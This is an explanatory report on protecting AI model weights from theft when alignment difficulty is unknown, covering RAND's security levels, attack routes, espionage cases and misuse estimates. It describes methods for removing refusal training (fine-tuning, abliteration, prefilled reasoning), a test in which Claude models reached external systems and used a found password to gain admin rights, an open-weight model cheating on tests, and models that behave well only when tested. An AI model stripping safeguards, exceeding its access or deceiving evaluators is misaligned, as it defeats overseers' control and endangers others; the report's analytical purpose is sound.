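# Securing AI model weights against theft when the difficulty of alignment is unknown

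## What model weights are and why protecting them is said to help in every case

Model weights are the numbers an AI model learns during training. Anyone with a copy of them and suitable computers can run the model, so a developer that wants to decide who uses its model has to stop other people from copying the weights. Weight security is the effort to prevent such copying, whether by hackers, dishonest or coerced employees, or intruders who reach the machines themselves. Much of its vocabulary comes from *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American research organisation RAND. The report found that discussion of weight security was already spreading from AI companies to governments, because a stolen model might one day threaten national security as well as profits.

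Many people who worry about advanced AI recommend protecting model weights because they think it is worth the money however hard it turns out to be to make powerful AI systems do what people intend. Nobody knows how hard that will be, and the value of many other measures depends on it. Whoever sets the security budget has to judge this argument before the difficulty is known.

### What a training run leaves behind

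The AI models at issue are neural networks, which consist of layers of simple processing units joined by connections. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes a weight as the strength of one connection. During training, the network processes an example, and an algorithm measures the error in its output and adjusts the weights to make the error smaller. Over billions or trillions of examples, the network learns to do things like write French or debug software. No programmer decides what any single connection is for, and the network's abilities lie in the weights taken together.

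GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, had more than 173 billion weights. Stored at two bytes each, a common format, they take up about 350 gigabytes, which fits on a laptop's drive. RAND put the size of frontier models (those that match or exceed the most capable of their time) in the terabyte range by 2024.

The first and largest stage of training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and Bengio and colleagues estimate that developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Copying the resulting file costs almost nothing, and a one-terabyte file crosses a ten-gigabit-per-second connection in about 13 minutes. The file's size does help the defender somewhat. If the developer caps outgoing traffic at one megabyte per second, the same copy takes more than eleven days, which leaves time to notice.

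RAND focused on weights rather than a developer's other secrets for two reasons. First, weights embody all the expensive inputs to a model, namely the chips, the data and the improvements to the training method. Second, weights are easier to guard than the other ingredients. Many engineers need to know a model's architecture (the layout of its layers and connections), and any of them can memorize it. Much training data comes from public sources. But weights sit on a limited number of machines, and most people who work with them never need to read the whole file.

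A thief who steals a model's weights does not learn how to build the model's successor. That knowledge, called algorithmic insights, is in code, documents, messages and people's memories. A later RAND study of how to protect it judged it far harder to contain than weights.

### A customer and a thief

Most people who use a frontier model never have access to its weights. They send text to the developer's servers and get text back, usually through an application programming interface (API), which lets other software call the model. The developer can filter inputs and outputs, watch for suspicious patterns, close an account, or withdraw the model altogether. These safeguards are outside the model. Developers also train models to refuse harmful requests, and that training is part of the weights.

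A thief can run a stolen model on other machines, without the developer's filters, monitoring or account bans. The stolen model still has its refusal training, but the thief can remove it with further training. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) cites a team that did this to Llama 2-Chat 70B, whose weights Meta had published, for under $200 of computing. The developer also cannot fix or recall the stolen copy.

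The thief's other needs are modest by comparison. In the interview *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Nevo, whose team wrote the RAND report, listed chips to run the model on, some knowledge of its architecture and some skill in machine learning. He called these "fairly small potatoes" beside the cost of training. Figures from the time support his view. Running a large language model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is about three-quarters of a word), while GPT-4's training reportedly cost $78 million, enough to pay for more than 15 trillion tokens.

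That comparison has weakened somewhat since. Much of the recent progress in AI comes from models that work through many intermediate steps before they answer, and Bengio and colleagues note that these models need more computing power each time someone uses them. A criminal group with a handful of chips would get less out of a stolen model of this kind than a state with a data centre would, but a few thousand answers would be enough for some crimes.

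Asked whether a stolen model loses its value once the next one appears, Nevo separated two concerns on which the rest of the argument depends. If the worry is competition between countries, the model's age matters, though he thought a theft might still put the thief years ahead of where it would otherwise have been. If the worry is that somebody will use the model to do something terrible, it hardly matters that the developer has a better one a few months later. Companies tend to describe their motives a little differently. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) cites misuse and the protection of intellectual property, and describes the weights after the final stage of training, when the model is most useful, as attackers' likely first target.

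### Five levels of security

RAND defined five security levels, SL1 to SL5, to describe how well a developer protects its weights. Each level corresponds to a class of attacker that a system at that level should be able to stop.

| Level | Attacker the system should stop | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Hobbyist hackers; experienced hackers who attack at random |
| SL2 | Professionals who make opportunistic attempts with moderate effort | Individual professional hackers; capable groups on low-priority jobs |
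| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Famous criminal hacking groups, well-funded terrorists, disgruntled employees, industrial spies |
| SL4 | Leading state hacking organisations in their standard operations | Operations of a kind that the top cyber powers can run more than 100 times a year |
| SL5 | The same organisations in their top-priority operations | The handful of operations to which the most capable states give priority |

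The levels are cumulative, so a system at SL3 should also stop everyone in the rows above it. SL2 does not cover insiders (people with legitimate access who steal or sabotage), whom RAND regarded as one of the biggest risks to a company at that level. SL4 and SL5 differ mostly in how badly the attacker wants the weights, since the same intelligence service can appear in both rows.

RAND defines systems at SL1 to SL4 as ones that can "likely" stop their attackers, but for SL5 it requires only that this claim be plausible. RAND also wrote in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5, and the experts it interviewed agreed much more about the low levels than the high ones. Some thought the measures listed for SL3 would be enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. The scale is still in use. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart,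 Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) adopts RAND's definition of SL5 and bases a standard for AI data centres on it.

A level describes a degree of protection, and RAND stated explicitly that it does not imply which degree a given model needs. RAND also excluded models whose weights are not critical to secure and models whose weights the developer has already published.

### How hard alignment might be

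Alignment means making an AI system reliably pursue the aims its developers and users intend. Alignment difficulty is how much time, money and new science that takes. In *Core views on AI safety* (2023), the developer Anthropic described the uncertainty as a spectrum from very easy to impossible and divided it into optimistic, intermediate and pessimistic scenarios. In *Ten Levels of AI Alignment Difficulty*, Sammy Martin (2023) divided the same spectrum into ten steps, each defined by the technique that would be sufficient for alignment. Together, the two schemes give three usable cases.

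In the easy case, a developer who applies current methods with care gets a system that behaves as it should. One such method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and training favours the highly rated ones. Another has an AI system do much of the rating. The remaining dangers are misuse and the systems' effects on economies and the balance of power between states.

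On Martin's scale, the intermediate case begins where good behaviour in tests stops being good evidence of alignment. A system that can tell what its examiners want may have learned to behave that way in tests while pursuing other goals. Catastrophe is then a real possibility, but enough scientific and engineering work can prevent it, for example by developing AI assistance for human supervisors or tools that inspect a model's internal processes. A developer racing against competitors may not have time for this work.

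In the hard case, current alignment methods fail, perhaps in ways that tests miss, and years of intense research may not produce better ones. Anthropic defined its pessimistic scenario more narrowly, as one where alignment is essentially unsolvable, and concluded that in that case nobody should develop very advanced AI. The hard case here also includes problems that decades of work might solve, because over the next several years they would look much like unsolvable ones.

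It is difficult to know in advance which case applies. Anthropic warned that the most pessimistic scenarios might look like optimistic ones until very powerful systems exist, so smooth progress today is weak evidence that alignment is easy. The difficulty may also change with the model. Martin thought in 2023 that existing models needed only the second or third of his ten techniques, and that the next generation might need the fifth. A budget-holder could therefore face the easy case with this year's model and the intermediate case with its replacement.

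### Two versions of the claim

Weight protection is supposed to help in all three cases, but in different ways. In the easy case, it prevents misuse. Martin points out that the misuse risk from an aligned system does not depend on how hard it was to align, so the easier alignment proves, the larger misuse's share of the total danger. Alignment offers little defence against this, because a thief who has removed the safeguards has a capable system that does what the thief wants.

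In the intermediate and hard cases, protection is supposed to give developers more time. Martin wants governance measures that give the leading projects time to put alignment solutions into practice, and Anthropic feared that competitive races could push companies or nations to deploy untrustworthy systems. A rival that steals the weights gets the model without the months of work, which leaves the leading developer less time to be careful. The thief may also run a system with hidden faults and know less about them than the developer does.

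Anthropic calls its research programme a portfolio, a mixture of projects chosen because nobody knows which scenario is real. Weight protection would be an unusually attractive part of that portfolio because it would help in every scenario. That is a strong claim, and people who make it often shift between two versions of it.

V is the value of a given amount of protection, meaning its benefits minus its costs and any harm it does. V may differ from case to case.

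- The strong form holds that V is positive in the easy case, in the intermediate case and in the hard case.
- The weak form holds that V is positive on average, once each case counts in proportion to its probability.

The strong form implies the weak one, but not the reverse. If, to use invented numbers, protection is worth +5 in the easy and intermediate cases and −2 in the hard case, the strong form is false, but the weak form is true as long as the hard case has a probability below five in seven, or about 71%. If protection is worth −20 in the hard case instead, the threshold drops to 20%, and plenty of informed people would give the hard case a higher probability than that.

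The strong and weak forms require different evidence. Defending the strong form requires knowing the sign of V in every case, but not how likely each case is, and a single case where protection backfires would refute it. Martin gives a general reason to look for such a case: he argues that strategies that are beneficial, even necessary, when alignment is easy can be disastrous when it is hard. The weak form can be true even if protection backfires in some cases, but its defenders have to estimate how large the gains and losses are and how probable each case is, and Anthropic itself thought such predictions very hard to make. A budget-holder needs only the weak form to be true, though the strong form, if it held, would spare them the argument about probabilities.

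Much of the case for protecting weights covers the benefits but not the costs. For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and elsewhere to rank areas of AI security. The respondents ranked a national strategy to deter states from stealing or sabotaging critical AI assets first for importance, but a shared hub of security guidance first for cost-effectiveness. The most important measure is therefore not necessarily the best use of additional money. Several of the paper's authors disclose that they work for Irregular, a firm that sells security assessments to AI laboratories.

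The answer also depends on the level of protection. Costs rise steeply from one security level to the next, so the strong form of the claim could be true of SL2 but false of SL5. Anyone who says that protecting weights helps "in every case" should name the level, and probably the date, since RAND expected some SL5 measures to take years to implement.

Someone who has to decide how much protection to buy therefore needs answers to these questions, roughly in this order:

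1. Who would steal weights, by what routes, and how often has it happened?
2. If alignment is easy, how much misuse does protection prevent?
3. If alignment is hard, how much of a careful developer's lead does protection preserve, and does the developer use that lead to be careful?
4. How much of a model's ability reaches other people without any theft, through published research, departing staff or training on the model's outputs?
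5. In what circumstances does protection do little, or do harm?
6. Which security level does a given model call for?
7. How early must the work start, given how long it takes?
8. What does it cost, in money and in slower research, and who should pay?
9. How much openness and outside research does it sacrifice?
10. How can anyone outside the company check that the protection is real?
11. Does the total come out positive across the three cases, and under which probabilities does it turn negative?
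12. Which of these answers rest on good evidence, and what would settle the others?

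## Who would steal weights, and what has happened so far

RAND ranked its five classes of attacker, one for each security level, by the skill and resources behind an operation. It put criminal hacking groups and a company's own employees in the same class because stopping either costs about the same, although the necessary measures only partly overlap. A developer could therefore spend enough for SL3 and still lose its weights to an employee if most of the money went to keeping outsiders out.

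States dominate the two highest classes of attacker, and RAND collected some public figures on their resources. American spy agencies carried out 231 cyber operations in 2011. In 2020 the US Department of Defense set aside at least $3.7 billion for cyber operations and another $2.6 billion for training. North Korea allegedly spends $400 million to $800 million, and a remark by the FBI's director implied that China has more than 175,000 hackers. None of these is a budget for stealing AI models, and some are old or rest on a single person's word. The figures still matter because states reuse what they build. A criminal group might have to pay $500,000 for an unknown flaw in a web browser, while a state that already has one pays little more to use it again.

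Most of RAND's analysis assumes that the state trying to steal weights is foreign. A developer would have a much harder time protecting its weights if its own government ran domestic cyber or physical operations to steal them.

### Thirty-eight routes to the weights

RAND listed 38 ways to steal weights, or to get closer to stealing them, in nine categories. It included a method if it found evidence that somebody had used it successfully. It also included a few that most of the experts who commented thought were new but likely, or that several experts said attackers had used in secret.

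| Category | Routes | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code | 4 | Exploiting software flaws, from old ones the victim never fixed to ones the maker does not know about |
| Compromising existing credentials | 4 | Deceiving staff, cracking passwords, using exposed logins |
| Undermining the access control system | 4 | Weaknesses or hidden backdoors in the system that checks who may enter |
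| Bypassing the main security system | 3 | Configuration mistakes, forgotten copies, less secure ways in |
| AI-specific attacks | 5 | Flaws or sabotage in machine-learning software, and rebuilding a model from its answers |
| Nontrivial access to data or networks | 3 | Wiretaps, signals that leak from equipment, reaching machines that have no internet connection |
| Unauthorised physical access | 7 | Anything from a planted device to an armed break-in or a military takeover |
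| Supply chain attacks | 3 | Equipment, code and vendors that the developer relies on |
| Human intelligence | 5 | Bribes, extortion, spies who apply for jobs, pressure on the organisation, access that the organisation itself approves |

Two of the AI-specific routes, model extraction and distillation, work through a model's answers, so locking up the weights file does not stop them.

Experts then scored how feasible each route was for each class, from 1 (low) to 5 (high). RAND interviewed 32 people, most of whom commented on only a minority of the routes, and published what it called a conceptual "center of mass" of their opinions. Each score estimates the chance that one operation, by whichever member of the class is best at that kind of attack, would succeed against an average technology company with SL1 protection. It also accounts for whether the attacker would be willing to try, given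 the cost and the risk. An operation succeeds if it gets the attacker closer to the weights, even if several obstacles remain before they have a copy.

A developer with much better protection than SL1 should therefore face lower odds than the scores suggest. But each score covers a single operation, and attackers can try again. To use invented numbers, if a route works for one operation in twenty and various attackers make 50 independent attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.95^50, or about 92%.

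RAND placed each defence at the lowest security level whose attackers could feasibly use the route it blocks, so the levels roughly show which class of attacker can use which route. SL1 covers the basics, such as software updates and a second login step, because even amateurs can exploit their absence. SL2 adds email security, strict password rules and checks on suppliers. At SL3 a developer has to assume that the attacker is an insider, knows of flaws that the software's makers do not, or has studied the system for longer than its builders. SL4 adds protection against eavesdropping on the machines that store the weights.

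Eight of the 38 routes are probably feasible only for attackers in one or both of the two highest classes. A criminal group or an insider might use the other 30. Some are cheap, and RAND mentions a $180 USB cable that can give an attacker full remote control of a device.

The experts largely agreed about digital attacks. They disagreed much more about physical break-ins, supply chains, human spies and what the strongest states can do, and those are the areas where someone deciding whether to fund SL4 or SL5 most needs an answer. RAND thought its assessments might be too low, partly because most advanced hacking groups go undetected for years. Many of the national security experts it consulted said the vast majority of the best-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public.

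### What states have taken from other targets

Two American cases show how much a state can steal. In 2016 Su Bin, a Chinese businessman, pleaded guilty to conspiring with hackers in China who spent years stealing files on American military aircraft from Boeing and other companies. The F-35 was among their targets. In 2015 the US Office of Personnel Management, which held the background checks of people with security clearances, disclosed that intruders had taken the records of 21.5 million people. American officials blamed China.

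Both thefts were long operations involving large volumes of data, which suggests that states are patient and want a lot of data. The cases are weaker evidence that no defence holds against a state, though some people cite them as proof of it. The personnel office's own inspector general had criticised its security for years. Details of a fighter aircraft are spread across many contractors, whereas a developer can keep its weights on a limited number of machines.

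Other victims in RAND's account, including American intelligence agencies, Iran's nuclear programme, Google and Microsoft, had invested heavily in security. The intelligence agencies are probably the closest comparison with an AI developer, because the hacking tools they lost were, like weights, valuable digital files that few people should handle. WikiLeaks published a collection of the CIA's tools in 2017, and a jury later convicted a former CIA programmer of leaking them.

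States have also used employees of technology companies as spies. In 2022, a jury found Ahmad Abouammo, a former Twitter employee, guilty of spying for Saudi Arabia, according to a *Wall Street Journal* story in Mint. Prosecutors said he had passed on private information about users linked to critics of the kingdom in exchange for hundreds of thousands of dollars. He received a 42-month sentence.

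### Leaked weights and stolen know-how

Bengio and colleagues found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025, and none of the 2026 incidents below is a confirmed weight theft. This is limited reassurance if developers would not notice a theft.

Weights have leaked without a break-in. In February 2023 Meta offered its LLaMA models to researchers who applied for access, and about a week later somebody posted a copy online for anyone to download. In January 2024 the head of Mistral, a French developer, confirmed that an employee of one of its customers had leaked a model. RAND counts at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly. Meta and Mistral had both given the weights to outsiders, any of whom could leak them, so stronger defences at the two companies would not have helped.

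The best-documented theft from a leading AI company involved know-how. Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, began uploading confidential files to a personal cloud account in May 2022 and continued for almost a year, according to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?* The files described Google's AI chips and the software that joins thousands of them into a supercomputer for training models. During that time he discussed a senior job with one Chinese start-up, and he later founded another. Prosecutors said he had an intern use his Google badge while he was in China to make it look like he was at the office. In December 2023, less than two weeks before he left Google, he downloaded the material to his own computer.

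A San Francisco jury convicted Ding in January 2026 on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. In August the judge, Vince Chhabria, threw out the espionage counts. According to Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*, he ruled that the evidence could not show beyond reasonable doubt that Ding knew or intended, when he took the files, that he would benefit the Chinese government. The trade-secret convictions stood, and on 1 September Chhabria sentenced him to one day less than twelve months in prison. Ding is appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. In October the United States imposed sanctions on five Chinese entities with ties to him (Hess, 2026, *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*). Press accounts still say that Ding stole for China, although the judge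 found the evidence insufficient to prove it.

At trial, prosecutors presented more than 2,000 pages of confidential material. A cap on outgoing traffic strict enough to delay the theft of weights by days would probably let that many pages through in minutes. Some know-how can be stolen without transferring any files. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* points out that a thief can pick some of it up from a brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen.

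### The recording device at OpenAI

In October 2026 the FBI arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi engineer at OpenAI, over an audio recorder hidden behind a television in an executive conference room. He is charged with intercepting spoken conversations, which carries up to five years in prison, and has pleaded not guilty. Prosecutors have not charged him with stealing trade secrets or acting for a foreign government.

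Prosecutors have made wider allegations in a court filing, according to Antena 3's *Un inginer saudit de la OpenAI a înregistrat în secret ședințele companiei*, a Romanian summary of *Financial Times* reporting. They said that Alfozan had more than 160 hours of recordings, including at least one meeting between OpenAI and representatives of a foreign government. They also said that he had been in contact with Saudi Arabia's communications ministry and had searched for internal information about its dealings with OpenAI. His lawyers replied that prosecutors had offered no evidence that he worked for Saudi intelligence, and described him as an overly curious tinkerer.

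Hindustan Times' *‘No spy story’* reports that prosecutors told the court they knew of no evidence that Alfozan had engaged in espionage, stolen trade secrets or acted as a foreign agent. A week later, at the latest hearing on 24 November, they said they had found trade-secret material on his computer, but the charge did not change. The judge, Alex Tse, said there was "no spy story" at that point and ordered Alfozan's release on a $1 million bond. The trial is due to start on 20 January 2027, though the defence plans to ask for a delay.

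The case does not involve weights. OpenAI said it had no indication that Alfozan had improperly accessed model weights, source code or customer data, according to the Israeli report *הסיפור שמסעיר את ארה"ב* (Kikar HaShabbat). Prosecutors allege that he recorded dozens of meetings over three weeks in September. If so, most of the recording went unnoticed, although OpenAI found the recorder about two days after prosecutors believe he installed it.

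### How easily outsiders and staff got in

After the arrest, five people who knew OpenAI's security practices told Reuters, whose story The Indian Express carried, that staff had been warning managers and the board about lax controls since before ChatGPT launched in 2022. OpenAI kept most of its code in a single shared repository, so anyone with access could see the technical details of many projects unrelated to their own work. Three of the sources said the company had not regularly reviewed the security of internal tools, including the isolated environments in which researchers test new models.

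OpenAI replied that the shared store does not contain the weights, that much of its most sensitive work is in separate stores with strict controls, and that it now reviews its internal tools regularly. The allegations come from unnamed people and the reassurances from the company itself, and outsiders cannot easily check either. One source said that a senior executive moved a quarter of OpenAI's production engineers to security infrastructure in August, which suggests that the company saw a problem before the arrest.

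Outsiders have entered AI companies' systems at least three times, by the accounts in the same story:

- In 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's Slack, its internal messaging system, and took details about GPT-4. OpenAI said the hacker reached only channels that were open to the whole company.
- In July 2026 three researchers at the security firm Hacktron AI broke into the ChatGPT accounts of several OpenAI employees and reached some internal systems, including the shared code store. OpenAI thanked them and said it had taken steps to prevent similar attacks.
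- In late October 2026 a security start-up, Cathedral Systems, said it had hacked into Anthropic and reached Slack channels where employees discussed sensitive details of models. Anthropic's account was narrower, listing some business contact information and a set of basic user account records.

Security firms gain publicity from break-ins, and victims have reason to play them down, so the truth about the Anthropic case may lie anywhere between the two accounts. None of the three intruders claimed to have copied weights, but at least two reached places where staff keep the know-how for building models. This fits RAND's view that weights are easier to guard than that know-how.

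The companies have responded partly by hiring people with counterintelligence experience. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) relays a *Financial Times* report that OpenAI has recruited from the CIA and that Anthropic has recruited from the intelligence community for roles monitoring its own staff. OpenAI's head of corporate security spent nearly 24 years at the FBI. Anthropic also disclosed, in its filing for a stock market listing, that people using false identities had applied for its jobs, a route RAND classes as human intelligence. According to Mint, OpenAI's training includes the example of a spy who brings a child to a playground as cover for befriending an employee.

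U.S. Representative Ro Khanna of California also raised the issue in letters to five AI developers. A delay described in Anthropic's filing is a stronger sign that the company takes the threat seriously. UA.News' *Anthropic halted AI model training for over a month* reports that Anthropic postponed the first stage of training a new model for more than a month while it strengthened protection against the theft of weights and other intellectual property.

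### AI as a tool for attackers

In June 2026 the intelligence agencies of the Five Eyes, an alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, warned that AI is making attackers better. The Hacktron break-in a month later was a small demonstration, in which the three professional researchers used an Anthropic model to get into OpenAI. It does not prove that an amateur could have done the same. Reuters also noted that OpenAI's shared code store was so dense and complicated that it may once have deterred some intruders, but AI agents can now sift through material on that scale.

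RAND published its feasibility scores in 2024 and warned that the feasibility of some attack routes might change substantially. If a good model lets a small team do the work of a large one, attackers become more capable without larger budgets. A developer that planned for SL3 because it feared only criminals may now face some criminals who can use a few of the routes that RAND thought only states could use.

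AI systems have also broken into other organisations' computers. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI agents being tested hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic disclosed in its filing that four of its models reached real external systems during security tests because an error left the test environment connected to the internet. One of them found a stored password and used it to gain administrator rights on another organisation's system. Anthropic found no evidence that the models had tried to evade human oversight. Still, an AI agent inside a developer's network starts much closer to the weights than any outside hacker, and RAND's five classes of attacker include only people.

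## If alignment is easy: estimating the misuse that protection prevents

An aligned model does what its users intend, and after a theft the thief is one of those users. Easy alignment probably also helps the thief because, if a developer can easily fit a model to its own aims, a thief can easily refit the stolen copy to different ones.

Protection prevents misuse only to the extent that it makes theft less likely and that a stolen copy would allow harm beyond what people could do anyway. As a formula:

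misuse prevented = (p₀ − p₁) × (H − A)

Here p₀ is the chance of theft without the protection and p₁ is the chance with it. H is the harm that people with a stolen copy would do, and A is the harm the same people would do with tools they can already get. To use invented numbers, suppose protection cuts the chance of theft from 10% to 4%, and thieves would do $5 billion of damage with the stolen model or $4 billion with a model that anyone can download. The protection then prevents $60 million of expected damage. Ignoring the downloadable model would give $300 million.

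Nobody has reliable dollar figures for H or A. There is better evidence on how much of a model's safety remains after it is stolen, and on how the best closed models compare with those attackers can download.

### The safeguards a thief leaves behind

Anthropic offers the same weights as two products. Claude Fable 5 is available to the public, while Claude Mythos 5 goes only to vetted partners who defend important software. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), Fable 5 has extra safeguards, mainly classifiers that detect requests about cyberattacks, biology and chemistry. When a classifier triggers in Anthropic's own apps, a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. Fable 5 therefore performs about as well as Opus 4.8 on cyber tasks, while Mythos 5 scores far higher than both at skills such as building exploits (working attacks that use a software flaw). A thief who copied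 the weights behind Fable 5 would have Mythos 5, because the classifiers would still be on Anthropic's servers.

Someone running stolen weights also avoids the monitoring and account bans on the developer's servers. Anthropic has published accounts of criminals and spies who had Claude carry out parts of their attacks, which it could see because they were using its service. Saxe, in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, expects more such attacks once people can run capable models privately. He describes attackers managing teams of AI agents that break into a network and spread through it, with the attackers checking on them only occasionally.

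The stronger these safeguards are, the more a thief gains by escaping them. If a customer could get the same help by rewording a request, stealing the weights would add little except privacy. Anthropic describes breaking Fable 5's cyber safeguards as "extremely difficult (though not impossible)". If the developer's own assessment is right, a thief gains a lot.

According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, the nonprofit SaferAI gave offensive hacking and risky biology tasks to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Zhipu AI (Z.ai), and the model refused none of them. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish the hacking benchmark on it. Stealing the weights of Opus 4.7 would therefore give a criminal help that a paying customer cannot easily get. Stealing GLM-5.2's weights, had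 they been secret, would have given the criminal much less additional help.

### Training away the refusals

A stolen copy keeps its refusal training, but anyone with the weights can train the refusals away. *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B* (Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish, 2023) describes the $200 experiment. The researchers used a single graphics processor (GPU) to train a small add-on to the network instead of retraining all of it. Afterwards the model refused about 1% of harmful requests on two sets of test questions and did about as well as before on tests of general ability.

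Palisade's follow-up, *Badllama 3* (2024), reported an even lower price. Standard methods removed the safety training from Llama 3 70B in 45 minutes for less than $2.50, and newer ones did it in 30 minutes. The result was an add-on of less than 100 megabytes that anyone with a copy of Llama 3 could attach. One skilled person could do the work for everyone else who had the model, and the same would be true if a stolen model were passed around.

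The most detailed recent test is of GLM-5.3, which Zhipu released in August 2026. Zhipu had announced a two-week delay before publishing the weights to test and strengthen the model's safety controls, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). In September, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) described how Anthropic's researchers got around those controls. According to Kumari's *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (2026), the model refused a plainly malicious request but complied 64% of the time when the researchers presented the request as an authorised security exercise. When they wrote the beginning of the model's private reasoning, the figure rose to 92%.

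They also used a method called abliteration, which reduces or removes a model's tendency to refuse by editing the weights directly. The modified model went along with the malicious request in every case tested. Its refusal rate on two benchmarks of harmful requests fell from above 90% to about 3% and 2%. It still refused 12% of requests on a third, according to ITmedia's Japanese report *「AIで攻撃」が現実味を増す中で 「GLM-5.3」が示したオープンウエートモデルの危うさ*. The three figures average about 6%, the same rate that Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities* gives for GLM-5.3. That article gives 14% for the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash. The modified model did as well as the original on tests of scientific ability and lost only a few percent on some hacking tests.

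Abliterating the Flash version took about 2,200 GPU-hours, which Anthropic valued at $4,400. That is far more than the $2.50 it cost in 2024, so removing safeguards has not become steadily cheaper. It is still a small expense for a criminal group, and the group may not have to pay it if the model is published, since others may release modified versions. Other developers did so within days of GLM-5.3's launch.

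Fasano and colleagues report that their attacks failed against safeguarded Claude models. This is weak evidence about a stolen Claude, because a thief would have the weights and could try abliteration, which edits them to remove refusals. Refusal training has been removed from Llama 2, Llama 3 and GLM-5.3, and there is no strong reason to expect Claude's to resist removal.

### What attackers can already download

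GLM-5.3 also affects A, the harm that people could do without stealing anything. Anthropic ran it on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws in the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs web pages' code into working attacks. GLM-5.3 succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had thought too dangerous for general release that spring, succeeded in 56. The difference is small enough to be chance. On 100 tasks from an internal Anthropic benchmark, GLM-5.3 took full control of the target program in 4 and Mythos Preview in 6.

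Judging by these tests, a criminal who stole Mythos Preview in October 2026 would have had little advantage over one who downloaded GLM-5.3. The same theft in May would have mattered much more. Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, two other leading open-weight models, scored zero on the internal benchmark, as did GLM-5.3's predecessor. So protecting weights mostly prevents misuse of the newest models, and it prevents less as open-weight models improve.

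Anthropic has a commercial interest in these results, because it sells closed models that compete with cheaper open ones. But its findings broadly match those of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing body, which called GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model released up to that point. Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) reports that in tests by the security firm Irregular, the model refused none of 13 simulated attacks and completed three of them at least once, Irregular's best result for an open-weight model.

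Irregular also found a reason to discount some hacking scores. In a separate test, it asked GLM-5.3 to find flaws planted in open-source code. The model had apparently seen much of the code in training, and code it reconstructed from memory contributed to roughly 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined. Real attackers often target open-source software too, so this memory can still help in practice. But the scores probably overstate how well the model would do on a company's private code.

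The harm done with open-weight models could overstate the harm from theft, because publishing weights gives them to every criminal at once, whereas a thief might keep a stolen copy secret. It could also understate that harm, because publication helps people who defend software, while theft gives them nothing new. Anthropic's partners used Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 flaws in critical software before similar models became widely available.

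### What the strongest closed models would add

CAISI estimated that GLM-5.3 was about four months behind the best American models across its hacking benchmarks. Part of that gap may lie in long attacks, where a model has to plan and recover from failures. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) simulates a 32-step attack on a corporate network of about 20 machines, which it thinks would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports that Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol nearly finished it. GLM-5.2 did about as well as a closed model from November 2025. The simulated network had no staff trying to stop the intruder, so even a model that finished might fail against a well-defended company.

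On 1 September 2026 OpenAI classed GPT-6 Astra as its first model at the Critical level for cyberattacks, the top of the company's own scale. It said it would give only a small group of testers access to the model's full hacking abilities. That restriction depends on the weights staying with OpenAI.

Developers judge the danger of their own models, and a company that calls its model dangerous is also advertising it. Sceptics accused Anthropic of exaggerating when it restricted Mythos Preview. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) notes their point that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 performed about as well on a range of hacking benchmarks. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) adds that researchers can already find many of the same flaws without such models. These objections lower the estimate of H − A but don't bring it to zero, because a person who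 can find a flaw in a week still gains something from a model that finds it overnight.

The claims about biology rest on less public evidence. Anthropic treats Mythos 5 as able to help make known chemical and biological weapons. It judges that the model falls short of Anthropic's next threshold, which concerns novel weapons, but calls this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It also thinks that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". Such actors already have money and probably laboratories and trained staff, and they are a much smaller group than everyone who might download a leaked model.

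### Computers, hands and existing skills

A thief needs hardware to run a stolen model. For GLM-5.3, Tom's Hardware describes a cluster of eight Nvidia H200 chips that costs hundreds of thousands of dollars to buy or about $30 an hour to rent. It says the weights alone need 306 gigabytes of memory, which fits the Flash version better than the full model. The Flash version has 320 billion weights, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. The full model uses a base of 700 billion, according to eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* (2026), and would take about 700 gigabytes at one byte per weight.

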